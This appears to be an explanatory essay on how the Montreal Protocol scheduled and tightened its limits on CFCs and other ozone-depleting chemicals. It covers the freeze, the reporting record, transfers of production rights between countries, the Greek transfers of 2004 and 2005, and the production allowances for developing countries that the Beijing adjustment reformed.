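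The consumption test made the cut even harder to stop. If 40 of the 60 parties had opposed it but accounted for only 60% of consumption, the limit would still have fallen. The test grew out of an American worry about being outvoted. The Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, a US government paper from May 1987, put the American and EC share of world production and consumption at about 75% and warned that many small countries could outvote them. The Vienna Convention gives each country one vote, so officials could not ask for weighted votes. They suggested requiring the winning side to also represent a minimum share of supply. Under the rule on the 50% cut, cancelling the cut therefore required support from both the large consumers and most of the small countries.

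The EC and Japan wanted the cut to take effect only if the parties voted for it, while Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand wanted it to take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. American officials thought the Soviet Union was leaning towards the second option. The US government was divided. Its chief negotiator, Benedick (1987), reported in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that the Interior Department and the White House science office wanted even the first 20% cut to require a vote in favour, and opposed any further cut. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted both cuts to be automatic. The White House (1987) settled the dispute on 25 June by instructing the delegation to seek both cuts, each taking effect unless two-thirds of the parties reversed it.

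The EC, Japan and the Soviet Union had still not endorsed the second cut in mid-July, according to a letter from the deputy secretary at the US Department of State (1987). They accepted it in September, under a rule that made the cut harder to cancel than in the July draft. Under the draft, opponents needed to represent only half of consumption to cancel it. But the draft also required any such decision within four years of entry into force, and the final text dropped that deadline. A company could therefore be more confident that the cut would happen, but would have to wait longer to be certain.

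The parties never used the rule. In London they replaced the conditional halving due in 1998 with an unconditional one due in 1995. The rule may still have helped reluctant governments to sign, since it left them a way out, and it gave the governments that wanted a deep cut one that would take effect without another negotiation.

### What the freeze achieved

A freeze appealed largely because it needed no substitutes. American industry supported an early one, according to the Domestic Policy Council. The US government would not go beyond a freeze on halons because it wanted to keep them for military uses. The halon freeze began in 1992, two and a half years after the CFC freeze.

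The freeze limited countries to their 1986 levels starting in 1989, so those whose consumption had grown in between had to make cuts. A country with growth of 5% a year was almost 16% above its limit and had to cut by about 14%. For countries that were not above their limits, the freeze prevented future growth. Scientists who compared computer models for UNEP in April 1987 predicted that a true worldwide freeze on CFC emissions would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050. The treaty's freeze was weaker because it covered only the countries that joined and gave Article 5 parties ten more years.

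A freeze can also test whether countries report properly before anything expensive depends on their figures. Reporting under the Protocol was poor. UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992) counts the reports that had arrived by August 1992.

| Data for | Parties required to report | Complete | Incomplete | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, non-Article 5 | 37 | 29 | 2 | 6 |
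| 1990, non-Article 5 | 36 | 23 | 2 | 11 |
| 1986, Article 5 | 41 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| 1990, Article 5 | 29 | 9 | 3 | 17 |

Six industrial countries had not supplied the 1986 figures the Secretariat needed to calculate their limits. Only two parties had reported for the first control period, July 1989 to June 1990, and only eight for the second. Spain's CFC consumption rose by 19% in 1990, which might or might not have been a violation, because EC members could meet the consumption limit jointly and the EC had not reported its total.

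These failures did little harm at the time, because most of the industrial countries that did report were already well below the freeze. With a 50% limit in force, the same gaps could have hidden large breaches. So the freeze revealed the problem before it could do much harm, but didn't solve it. The one change that clearly helped was the move to calendar-year control periods, which came from the drafting problem that the lawyers had noticed in 1987. The parties adopted it at the end of June 1990, before the first control period had ended.

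### Dates that firms could plan around

The size and timing of the 1987 steps roughly matched what American officials thought industry could do. In a letter attached to Benedick's briefing, the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, wrote that American firms could absorb the 20% cut with existing products and processes. The next 30% would need new substitutes, but eight to twelve years would give the market enough time to reward the research. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, believed that firmly scheduled cuts would create a strong incentive to develop safer chemicals. A White House working group added that some companies preferred a definite decision and advance notice, while others wanted to delay as long as possible.

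The scheduled dates proved unreliable for firms planning ahead. Under the London schedule, a country could consume 100% of its 1986 level in 1994. The Copenhagen meeting cut that limit to 25% with thirteen months' notice, and made the final date four years earlier. A company that had timed a new factory for the 1995 or 1998 step would have opened it too late for the new 1994 limit.

Companies did have other warnings. In September 1988, more than three months before the treaty took effect, Thomas called for a complete phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The London schedule included a commitment to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", and a group of governments at the meeting declared that they would end CFC production and consumption by 1997 at the latest. Firms could rely on the limit being no higher than a stated figure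 after a given date. Apart from the six months in 1993, that held for CFCs, and it made investing in substitutes safer than investing in more CFC capacity.

It is harder to show that the steps caused the investment. Some delegates in London said that deadlines had pushed their industries to look for replacements, while others credited a mixture of incentives and taxes, but all were describing their own governments' policies. DuPont also announced its five-year estimate for substitutes before formal negotiations began, although the estimate depended on incentives that a schedule of cuts could provide.

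### Changing only the numbers

The drafters wrote each step as a separate paragraph with the same wording, giving a starting date and a percentage that applied to both consumption and production. The parties replaced two of these paragraphs in London and again in Copenhagen. In the draft in UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, little of the consumption limit was left to negotiate. The sentence on the 1994 cut was complete except for square brackets around the words "twenty-five", which usually mean that governments have not yet agreed on the wording.

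London is a good test of how much time this saved, because the parties adopted two packages there on the same day. The tighter limits for CFCs and halons were adjustments, and they became binding on every party on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. New controls on ten other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform needed an amendment, which entered into force on 10 August 1992. By then, only 31 of the treaty's 83 parties (30 countries and the EC) had ratified it. If tightening the CFC limits had also required an amendment, the new limits would have bound only 37% of the parties that month.

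Even with an easy procedure, the EC and other governments got slower cuts in London than they wanted. The European Commission said it had accepted the CFC dates reluctantly and asked for another review in 1992. Three years earlier, it had thought a 20% cut was the most that enough countries would accept. The parties could act quickly on such a change of position because they did not have to renegotiate baselines, weights or definitions.

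Later meetings used the same method on other chemicals. In the University of Oslo's consolidated text, the HCFC limit for industrial countries falls to 35% in 2010. The parties later lowered that step to 25% but kept its date. Sometimes they changed more than the numbers. When they moved the CFC phase-out to 1996, they also added an exemption for uses they agreed were essential.

### The last half per cent

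Before the HCFC limit reaches zero, UNEP's *Annex C* allows industrial countries 0.5% of their baseline each year from 2020 until the end of 2029. The parties originally reserved this allowance for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners that already existed in 2020. A country with a baseline of 3,800 ODP-tonnes gets 19 ODP-tonnes a year, or about 345 tonnes of HCFC-22. This lets owners refill a working air conditioner after a leak instead of replacing it, but the amount is too small to support a market in new HCFC equipment.

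Article 5 parties get a larger allowance than industrial countries and more freedom over when to use it. Their allowance is 2.5% of the baseline, averaged over the ten years from 2030. A country with a baseline of 1,000 ODP-tonnes may therefore consume 250 over the decade, for instance 50 a year for five years and then nothing. Article 5 parties will probably need the larger allowance because more of their equipment will still be fairly new in 2030. Their limit stays at 32.5% of the baseline until the end of 2029, whereas industrial countries were limited to 10% for the five years before their own phase-out.

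The CFC schedule had no such remainder. Industrial countries had to stop in 1996, and owners of old equipment could use stocks or recovered gas. A remainder is therefore convenient but not essential. It may also reduce smuggling, because people who can't legally buy a refill are likely to buy an illegal one. The illegal trade in CFCs in the 1990s fits that explanation but does not prove it.

### A steady decline or an immediate ban

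Steps have an environmental drawback, since a country may stay at the old limit until the day before the next one begins. One comparison for the London schedule is a limit that starts at 100% in 1990 and falls by ten percentage points a year, also reaching zero in 2000.

| Schedule | Total allowed, 1990 to 1999, in years of 1986 supply |
|---|---|
| London steps | 6.45 |
| Tolba's 1987 proposal (20 points every two years) | 6.0 |
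| Ten points every year | 5.5 |

The London steps allow 17% more than the steady decline. They also give importers more reason to stockpile before a large cut, while an annual decline requires firms to make a modest change each year.

The main practical objection to an annual decline is that parties would always be checking compliance with the previous year's limit. Figures for 1990, for example, were not due until the end of September 1991, three months before that year ended. If a limit lasts several years, the parties can see whether countries are meeting it before the next cut. Steps also suit small countries, where one factory may account for much of the demand. When that factory converts, consumption drops all at once, and no government can spread the drop evenly over ten years. Large countries have enough factories for a smooth decline, and the treaty lets any party set stricter limits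 at home. An annual decline with the same final date would probably have protected the ozone layer better, but negotiators would have had to agree on ten limits instead of three or four.

The case for banning CFCs at once rests on how much the schedules still allowed. Even the Copenhagen version let the United States consume about 1.5 million ODP-tonnes between July 1989 and the end of 1995. Each further year of supply added to the damage, and Tolba told the London meeting that the Antarctic ozone hole would take 80 years to close even if all production stopped immediately.

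In 1987, however, refrigeration and many other uses had no ready substitute, and a ban needed the consent of the countries that would have to carry it out. The treaty could enter into force only after eleven countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, as the US Department of State's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) explained to American embassies. A ban that the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union rejected would have been unlikely to meet that condition.

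An immediate ban on spray cans alone would have been more practical, because alternatives existed. American officials considered proposing one in May 1987, but the Domestic Policy Council paper warned that the proposal could reopen arguments over fairness and market shares, in which the United States had the most to lose. The White House instructions did not include the ban.

For other chemicals, the parties varied the pattern a good deal. These are the consumption limits for industrial countries, with the year each begins.

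| Chemicals | Limits, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Halons | 100% (1992), zero (1994) |
| Ten other CFCs | 80% (1993), 25% (1994), zero (1996) |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 15% (1995), zero (1996) |
| Methyl chloroform | 100% (1993), 50% (1994), zero (1996) |
| Methyl bromide | 100% (1995), 75% (1999), 50% (2001), 30% (2003), zero (2005) |
| HCFCs | 100% (1996), 65% (2004), 25% (2010), 10% (2015), 0.5% (2020), zero (2030) |
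| Hydrobromofluorocarbons | Zero (1996) |
| Bromochloromethane | Zero (2002) |

The last two had a much smaller market than CFCs, so a ban disrupted little. Carbon tetrachloride had no freeze, and its first limit was an 85% cut. In London the parties had agreed to halve the limit on halons in 1995 and phase them out in 2000, but in Copenhagen they removed the middle step and took the limit from 100% to zero on 1 January 1994. Fire services could manage because most halon sits unused in cylinders for years, and owners can move it from a system they are retiring to one they still need. Refrigerators and foam factories had no comparable reserve of CFCs.

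## How can one country transfer production rights to another?

As the CFC limits fell, chemical companies had to run their factories far below capacity. Staff and maintenance cost nearly as much for a plant running at half capacity as for a full one, so each tonne became more expensive to make. Suppose two countries have one plant each. Each plant can make 10,000 tonnes a year and costs $6 million a year to keep open, plus $1,000 per tonne produced.

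| Limit in each country, as a share of capacity | Combined output (tonnes) | Cost per tonne with both plants open | Cost per tonne with one plant open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | $1,600 | One plant can't make this much |
| 50% | 10,000 | $2,200 | $1,600 |
| 25% | 5,000 | $3,400 | $2,200 |
| 15% | 3,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

Closing one plant saves $6 million a year, less the cost of shipping. But if countries could not transfer production limits, the plant that stayed open would still have only its own country's share, and the closed plant's customers would lose their supply. The OECD explains that the negotiators let parties transfer production to one another because they expected individual plants to fall below a viable scale.

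The treaty's term for such a transfer is "industrial rationalization". The 1987 text defines it as the transfer of all or part of one party's production limit to another, either to make production more efficient or to cover shortages expected after plants close. At the 50% limit, the first country in the example could transfer its 5,000 tonnes and close its plant, and the second could then make 10,000 tonnes. The transfer would not change either country's consumption limit, so if the second country made the full 10,000 tonnes, it would have to export 5,000, which the first could import.

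### From 25 kilotonnes to every party

In 1987 the negotiators restricted the full transfer right to small producers. Under Article 2, paragraph 5, in the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, a party could use it only if its 1986 CFC production was below 25,000 ODP-tonnes. Such a party could send rights to any other party or receive them from one. The Ozone Secretariat's figures put Greece (14,045 ODP-tonnes), Australia (15,385) and Canada (19,104) below the threshold, and Spain (33,728) and the Netherlands (42,331) above it.

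Paragraph 5 required only one of the two parties to be a small producer, so Canada could exchange rights with the United States, and Greece with the United Kingdom, but the United States and the United Kingdom could not use it with each other. Two large producers could still rationalize production between them, but only within an allowance of 10% (later 15%) of the receiving party's 1986 production. That allowance also had to cover supplies to Article 5 parties. Halon producers had only the 10% allowance, whatever their size, because paragraph 5 covered only CFCs.

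The treaty gives no reason for the threshold. A small producer probably had one plant, which would become uneconomic sooner than a large producer's several plants, so small producers had the strongest case for a transfer. The threshold also kept the biggest producing countries from concentrating most of the world's output in one place.

In London in 1990, the parties extended the right to transfer production to all parties, through an amendment that entered into force in August 1992. They also removed from paragraph 5 the requirement that transfers be for industrial rationalization. Article 1 still defines that term, as the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Montreal Protocol Substances Ozone* shows, but a party no longer needs to show that a transfer will save money or prevent a shortage.

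Two conditions remain in the Ozone Secretariat's current text. The two parties' combined production of any group of chemicals must not exceed their combined limit for that group, so one party can't give up halons to let another make more CFCs. Both parties must also notify the Secretariat no later than the time of the transfer, stating its terms and how long it lasts. Parties can now transfer production rights for HCFCs and HFCs as well, but not for the two groups that the parties banned outright.

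### Rights to supply developing countries

Industrial countries could make some CFCs for Article 5 parties even after their own limits reached zero. In 1993 a working group of the parties asked the Secretariat whether one producer could transfer this right to another, and whether an Article 5 party could receive production rights. UNEP published the answers in *Transfer of Production Rights under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol* (1993).

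The Secretariat concluded that producers could transfer the right to supply Article 5 parties, since the "calculated level of production" in paragraph 5 appeared to include production for those parties. To keep this production within their needs, the Secretariat suggested that an importing government could certify the quantity and state that the chemicals were for its own basic domestic needs. The supplier's government would then report these requests to the Secretariat every year.

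The Secretariat also thought that Article 5 parties could not take part in transfers until their own production limits began in 1999. The parties to a transfer must keep their combined production within the sum of their limits, and a country without a limit has nothing to add to that sum. The main risk was a transfer from such a country to an industrial one. If it had "transferred" 5,000 tonnes, the industrial country could have produced 5,000 tonnes more without the sender producing any less. A transfer in the other direction would have been pointless, because the receiving country could already increase production without it.

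The parties did not have to accept the Secretariat's reading of the text, but thirteen years later they relied on the same view of the right to supply Article 5 parties when they considered two transfers to Greece.

### Greece in 2004 and 2005

The ordinary CFC limit for industrial countries had been zero since 1996. In 2004, Greece made 2,793 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and reported all of it as supplies for Article 5 parties, for which it had a separate limit of 1,168 ODP-tonnes. In its November 2005 data report, the Ozone Secretariat listed this as production for Article 5 parties and did not mention a transfer.

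Greece then explained that it had received rights from the United Kingdom. The 2004 figures come from UNEP's *Decision XVIII/25*, which the parties adopted in 2006, and the 2005 figures come from *Decision XIX/21*, which they adopted in 2007.

| CFCs (ODP-tonnes) | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece's own limit | 1,168 | 730 |
| Rights received from the United Kingdom | 1,786 | 1,374 |
| New limit | 2,954 | 2,104 |
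| Greek production | 2,793 | 2,142 |
| Result | 161 under | 38 over |

For 2004, the parties accepted the calculation and found Greece in non-compliance only because it had not notified the Secretariat before the transfer. In 2005 Greece again notified the Secretariat late, and this time it also exceeded the enlarged limit by 38 tonnes. It attributed the excess to a misunderstanding about its baseline and to mistakes in its 1995 data, which it asked to revise. The Implementation Committee refused, mainly because Greece could not verify the new figures. The parties warned that further breaches could lead to measures including trade restrictions, though Greece had already ended CFC production in January 2006.

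Both transfers reported late took place before the parties first ruled on the matter, so the repeated lateness is less serious than it looks. The Secretariat needs notice of a transfer to tell whether a country that made 2,793 tonnes against a limit of 1,168 has broken the treaty or used an allowance transferred from another country. It also needs to know that the sender's limit has fallen by the same amount, or both countries could use the same rights.

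The Secretariat had been more relaxed about notices in the 1990s. Mullins (1997), in *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading*, a paper for the OECD, reports that the Secretariat had received none by January 1994, although companies had already made international transfers. The Secretariat did not consider this very important, because countries were within their national limits. This was reasonable, since if two parties each stay within their original limits, their combined production is also within the combined limit. But a notice becomes essential when the receiving country goes above its original limit, as Greece did.

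### Sharing consumption limits

A production transfer does not help a country that needs to use more of a chemical than its consumption limit allows. The treaty lets countries share consumption limits in two ways, both narrower than the rule for production.

Under Article 2, paragraph 5 bis, an industrial country may transfer part of its HCFC consumption limit to another industrial country if the sender consumed no more than 0.25 ODP-weighted kilograms of the original CFCs per person in 1989. The receiving country does not have to meet this test. For example, a qualifying country that has a limit of 65 ODP-tonnes but needs only 45 can transfer the other 20 to a country with a limit of 130, which may then consume 150.

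The test probably kept heavy CFC users from selling surplus allowances, since their HCFC baselines included a share of their past CFC consumption. The United States was far above the threshold, while Poland was well below it, with about 0.13 kilograms per person on its 1986 figures. UNEP's data reporting form still includes the notification rule for these transfers, although industrial countries now have only 0.5% of their HCFC baselines left to transfer.

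The European Union uses a broader arrangement. Under Article 2, paragraph 8, the members of a regional economic organisation may meet their consumption limits jointly. Suppose one member may consume 60 units and another 40. If they consume 70 and 25, they comply because their total of 95 is below their combined limit of 100. They must give the Secretariat the terms of their agreement before the date of the cut it covers, but they don't have to notify it each time consumption moves from one member to another. The arrangement can operate only if the organisation and all its members are parties to the Protocol.

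Joint compliance suits a common market because goods cross its internal borders without customs checks. In the 2004 accounts, the European Community had one CFC consumption baseline of 301,930 ODP-tonnes, close to that of the United States. Production limits remained national, so the United Kingdom and Greece, both members at the time, needed a transfer. The Ozone Secretariat's August 2025 data report still lists the EU as one party for consumption and France separately for production. The Kigali Amendment lets members extend their agreement to HFC production, in which case a company could move HFC output from one member country to another without a formal transfer.

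### How governments approve a trade

The treaty sets production limits for countries, but companies own the factories. The United States and the EU therefore divided their limits among producers, who negotiate transfers with each other and then ask governments to change the official figures.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a company may raise or lower its production allowances, or its allowances for supplying Article 5 parties, by trading with another party to the Protocol. The foreign government has to agree to the change for the current control period. Mullins reports that when an American company bought rights abroad, the EPA granted the extra allowances only after the seller's embassy declared that its country had reduced its production rights by the same amount.

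The EPA asks for similar evidence for HFCs. Its form for international transfers, reproduced as OMB.report's *Company Information* (2022), requires documents showing that the foreign country has enough "unexpended production rights". If a country with a limit of 50 units has already made 45 that year, it has 5 left to transfer. A responsible official must also sign a statement on whether the extra output is for export or the American market.

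In the 1990s, the European Commission and the member states concerned had to agree in advance to transfers involving EU companies. The Commission refused one or two proposals because they involved rights for future years that had not yet been clearly defined. The refusals made sense because the parties were still tightening the schedule, and a later cut could cancel most of the rights a company had bought.

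### How much companies transferred

No complete public count of transfers exists. The Secretariat's reports on 2003 and 2004 have annexes on production, trade, baselines and exemptions but none on transfers, and the list of issues in its August 2025 report does not include them. Companies also treated the trades as commercially sensitive until the phase-out dates had passed. The most detailed record, an EPA table that Mullins reproduces, covers CFCs, halons and the other chemicals that the United States was phasing out first.

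| Year | International trades by US companies | Quantity (tonnes, not weighted by ODP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 | 541 |
| 1993 | 4 | 11,695 |
| 1994 | 9 | 13,452 |
| 1995 | 6 | 10,329 |
| Total | 20 | 36,016 |

The table lists no international trades for 1989 to 1991, when the 25-kilotonne rule still applied. The rule may have held trading back, but most industrial countries were also well below the freeze in those years and had little need for extra rights. Elsewhere in the paper, Mullins puts the total at about 40 trades and 45,000 tonnes between 1989 and 1995. This doesn't match the table's count, and the paper does not explain the difference.

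Either way, the quantities traded internationally were modest. In 1994, the busiest year, the treaty allowed the United States to make about 77,800 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 15,800 of methyl chloroform, or at least 235,000 actual tonnes in total. International trades that year were less than 6% of that total. Between 1992 and 1995, American firms traded more than six times as much among themselves as they did internationally. The EPA figures don't show how much of the international total went into the United States and how much went out.

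EU companies traded between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes in 1992 and 1993, much of it between member states. That averages about 3 to 5% a year of the 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that EC factories made in 1986. The two Greek transfers, which total 3,160 ODP-tonnes, are the largest later ones on record here.

The numbers seem to be low because most producers either had enough rights of their own or were losing customers as fast as their limits fell, rather than because the paperwork was expensive. Mullins describes transaction costs as low, since few firms made these chemicals and they dealt with each other directly, typically in lots of a million kilograms.

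### Cheaper production or extra production?

Dow Chemical provides the clearest example of a transfer that saved money. When the market for methyl chloroform shrank, Dow closed its Canadian plant and moved 4,500 tonnes of production, about 40% of Canada's 1989 total, to the United States. Making more there and shipping it to Canada cost less than running two plants below capacity. Even after this consolidation, Dow stopped making methyl chloroform in the United States at the end of 1993, two years before the treaty required it.

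Mullins doesn't estimate how much Dow saved or how much transfers saved overall. Most transfers probably saved something, since companies had no reason to trade otherwise. But part of that saving could come from extra production that harms the ozone layer. Suppose a country has a limit of 50 units but only enough customers for 30. Countries can't keep unused production rights for later years, so the other 20 would lapse without a transfer. If the country transfers them to one that has customers, world production rises by 20 units while the combined limit stays the same. Requiring proof that the rights are unexpended doesn't prevent this, because rights the seller would never have used are the easiest to prove unexpended.

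The Greek transfers may be an example. The United Kingdom's ordinary limit for CFCs in 2003 was zero, so any net production would have exceeded it, but the Ozone Secretariat's list of countries above their production limits that year has no entry for British CFCs. Greece made 1,168 ODP-tonnes in 2003, exactly its limit. In 2004, with the transfer, Greece made 2,793 and the United Kingdom 486, so their combined output nearly tripled. The United Kingdom did not use its 2003 rights itself, though it may have transferred them to some other country.

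But total CFC production by the European producers on the two lists fell 44%, from about 16,400 ODP-tonnes in 2003 to 9,100 in 2004. Italy made 7,427 ODP-tonnes in 2003 and is absent from the 2004 list. Greece may have been replacing some of Italy's supply, which would be close to the original purpose of covering shortages after plants close. In their decisions, the parties don't mention Italy or identify who bought the Greek CFCs.

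The transfers probably kept the Greek plant busier for its last two years. In 2005, Greece's own limit would have allowed it to make 730 ODP-tonnes, about a third of what it made. Whether the plant would have closed earlier without the British rights depends on its costs, which neither decision gives. In 2004, it made 1,625 ODP-tonnes more than Greece's own limit allowed. Even if none of that excess would have been produced without the transfers, it was less than 3% of the CFC production that countries reported worldwide that year.

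On this evidence, transfers played only a small part in the phase-out, though they mattered to a few plants. They saved money when a company wanted to close one of two underused factories. A stricter rule could have cancelled part of each transferred amount to offset rights that the sender would not have used. Because so little was traded, that would have protected the ozone layer only slightly, and it would have given companies such as Dow less reason to close a plant early.

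## Why could producers exceed their limits to supply developing countries, and how did that end?

The Greek plant could legally make CFCs in 2005, nine years after Greece's ordinary limit had reached zero, because the treaty let producers make extra CFCs for Article 5 parties. These developing countries could use CFCs until the end of 2009, fourteen years after industrial countries had to stop, but most had no CFC factory. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006) counts 132 countries that consumed CFCs in 2004 without making any. Almost fifty countries imported less than one shipping container of CFCs (about 15 tonnes) that year.

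If every factory in the industrial countries had closed on schedule, developing countries that imported CFCs would have had to rely on the few Article 5 countries that made them, or build their own plants. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), a US rule on these exports, explains that the parties thought it unwise for developing countries to spend scarce money on new factories while industrial countries were closing theirs. New plants would also have given their owners a reason to resist the phase-out.

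The risk that countries would build new plants was greatest in the larger markets. Indonesia imported almost 4,000 ODP-tonnes in 2004, more than the Greek plant made that year. A country that needed only one container would never have built a plant, but it could have faced high prices or found no seller.

### Ten per cent, then fifteen

The negotiators let each producer exceed its limit by a share of its 1986 production, 10% at first and 15% once the ordinary limit reached zero. The 1987 text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office allowed this extra production to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties or for industrial rationalization. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1988), a speaker described the first purpose as a guarantee of supply to developing countries that used little of the controlled substances.

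Producers could use their extra production under the freeze to supply Article 5 parties or to take over production from another industrial country, but both uses counted against the same allowance. A country that made 100,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986 could make an extra 10,000. If it used 6,000 to take over another industrial country's production, only 4,000 remained for Article 5 parties. After the parties gave every country a general right to transfer production, they reserved the extra production under later CFC limits for the basic domestic needs of Article 5 parties.

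After the Copenhagen revision of 1992, the country's limits were as follows.

| Year | Ordinary production limit (ODP-tonnes) | Extra for Article 5 parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 1994 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| 1996 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The consumption limit kept the extra production out of the home market. From 1996 the country had to export every tonne produced under the allowance in the year it was made, or it would count as consumption. The EC had stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses by January 1995, a year early, but the European Commission (1998) notes that the EC kept exemptions for essential uses and for developing countries' basic domestic needs. So some European factories stayed open after the EC's phase-out.

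### What counted as a basic domestic need

The treaty did not define "basic domestic needs". At their first meeting, in May 1989, the parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision I/12C* (1989) that the term does not cover expanding the production of goods containing controlled substances in order to supply other countries.

An Article 5 country might use 600 tonnes of CFC-12 a year to fill refrigerators for its own people, while a manufacturer there wants another 500 tonnes for refrigerators to sell in Europe. Those 500 tonnes are not a basic domestic need, so a European chemical company may not use its allowance to supply them. Article 5 also uses the phrase "basic domestic needs", so the country can't use its ten-year delay to cover the 500 tonnes either.

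Without this reading, a refrigerator company could have moved its filling line to a developing country and shipped the finished goods home. The CFCs would have counted as the developing country's consumption, because the treaty does not count chemicals inside imported products. But the decision barred only expansion, not existing exports, and it gave no method for calculating how much a country needed. A chemical company selling cylinders of CFC-12 also could not easily know which refrigerators the gas would end up in.

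### An allowance larger than the market

The main flaw was that the parties had based the allowance on past production instead of developing countries' demand. From 1996, the country in the table could make 15,000 ODP-tonnes a year for export, even if its customers wanted only 2,000. The figure reflected its 1986 production, which was mostly for other buyers. It would also have stayed at 15,000 as Article 5 parties began their own cuts.

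The actual allowances were just as loose. The EC's allowance, 15% of its 1986 output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, was about 55,800 tonnes a year, and the American allowance was about 46,700 ODP-tonnes. Together they exceeded 102,000 tonnes. According to Brack and colleagues, all countries combined reported importing 88,094 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, and Article 5 producers were also selling into that market. The allowances were too large to restrict supply, and producers used far less than the full amount.

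It could still affect prices. An open factory can make one more tonne cheaply, so its owner has reason to accept almost any price that covers the raw materials. EPA says that a global oversupply of CFCs and some other chemicals kept prices so low that alternatives struggled to compete, leaving businesses no financial reason to switch. In a written answer in Hansard (2003), the British environment minister, Michael Meacher, warned that cheap CFCs could jeopardise developing countries' compliance with their own limits.

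Cheap CFCs abroad also made smuggling profitable once industrial countries had closed their own markets. Welch (2017), in *HFC Smuggling*, quotes an American prosecutor who said that importers of illegal CFCs got "a better return on their investment than cocaine". Brack and colleagues report an estimate of up to 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year in the mid-1990s, or about an eighth of the CFC production that countries reported for 1997. The estimate values this trade at $150 million to $300 million a year. That is $7.50 to $15 a kilogram, whereas the same report assumes $4 for smuggled CFCs a decade later.

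It is unclear how much of this came from factories working under the allowance. Brack and colleagues reason that widespread smuggling must mean that some production went unreported, that traders diverted legal production, or both. CFCs made for Article 5 parties were an obvious supply to divert, because the factories were legal and the buyers were far away. But smuggling into Europe and the United States declined in the late 1990s, before the parties reformed the allowance. Brack and colleagues mainly credit better enforcement and tighter rules, along with falling demand.

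The illegal trade then grew in Article 5 countries as their own freeze began. Smugglers brought about 900 tonnes into India over twelve months in 1999 and 2000, roughly a fifth of national consumption. One Indonesian smuggler told EIA of importing about 1,800 tonnes a year from China, itself an Article 5 party, so limits on European and American producers could not have stopped that trade.

### The Beijing adjustment

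The parties changed the formula in Beijing in December 1999. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1999), a country's CFC allowance became the average amount it had made for Article 5 parties from 1995 to 1997, subject to a schedule of cuts. Those years were already over, so no producer could inflate its average.

Assume the producer in the earlier example had made an average of 10,000 ODP-tonnes for Article 5 parties in those years. The table compares its allowance with the limits on its customers.

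| Period | Importers' limit, as a share of their own 1995–1997 average | Producer's allowance, as a share of its exports-related average | New allowance (ODP-tonnes a year) | Old allowance (ODP-tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2002 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 2003 to 2004 | 100% | 80% | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 2005 to 2006 | 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 15% | 15% | 1,500 | 15,000 |
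| From 2010 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 15,000 |

From 2003 to 2009, the new rule allows this producer 30,500 ODP-tonnes in total, compared with 105,000 under the old rule. The old rule had no end date, but the producer would have had almost no lawful customers after 2009.

The allowance cuts fall on the same dates as the importers' cuts, except for the 80% step in 2003, which comes two years before importers had to reduce anything. That step was a late addition. The June 1999 draft, UNEP's *The Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustments and Amendment* (1999), keeps the allowance at 100% until 2005. For the producer in the table, the addition reduced the allowance by a total of 4,000 ODP-tonnes over two years. Importers could make up the difference by buying from Article 5 producers, drawing on stocks or using less.

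The change of formula reduced the amount that one plant in Greece could make. Under the old rule, Greece could have made 15% of its 1986 production, or about 2,100 ODP-tonnes, every year. Its new limits were 1,168 ODP-tonnes in 2004 and 730 in 2005, which are 80% and 50% of an average of 1,460.

The final text also adjusts the average for transfers of production rights. The country that gave up the rights adds them to its average, and the country that received them subtracts them. If country A made 6,000 ODP-tonnes a year for Article 5 parties and transferred rights to another 2,000 to country B, which made 5,000 including those 2,000, A's average is 8,000 and B's is 3,000. The averages still add up to the 11,000 tonnes the two countries made, so they can't both claim the same tonnes. The adjustment also prevents a temporary transfer in the 1990s from permanently moving part of the allowance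 to B.

The parties used similar formulas for some other chemicals. Halon producers kept an allowance of 15% of their 1986 level until the end of 2001. The allowance then changed to their 1995–1997 average, and fell to 50% of that average in 2005 and to zero in 2010. The June draft also contained schedules for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, but the parties left those allowances unchanged in Beijing.

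The parties also created an allowance of the old type, a fixed percentage, for HCFCs. Industrial countries were to freeze HCFC production in 2004 but could exceed the limit by 15% to meet the basic domestic needs of Article 5 parties. A fixed percentage was easier to defend for HCFCs because Article 5 parties did not have to limit their use until 2016. The parties then asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), their expert advisers, to examine whether Article 5 parties could get enough HCFCs at affordable prices.

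### Would supply run short?

The Beijing baseline had its own weakness because it was an average of 1995 to 1997, when supply was plentiful. If producers sold more than importers needed in those years, the baseline included the surplus. By 2003 the British government was discussing with the European Commission whether the allowance should fall faster.

That year, UNEP's *Decision XV/2* stated the parties' aim of supplying enough to meet Article 5 parties' basic domestic needs, but not so much that it discouraged them from phasing out the chemicals. The parties asked TEAP to estimate how much CFC and carbon tetrachloride Article 5 parties would need from 2004 to 2010, and how much producers in both classes of countries could make. TEAP was also to compare bulk prices with those of the alternatives, and to take into account recycling and better training of refrigeration technicians.

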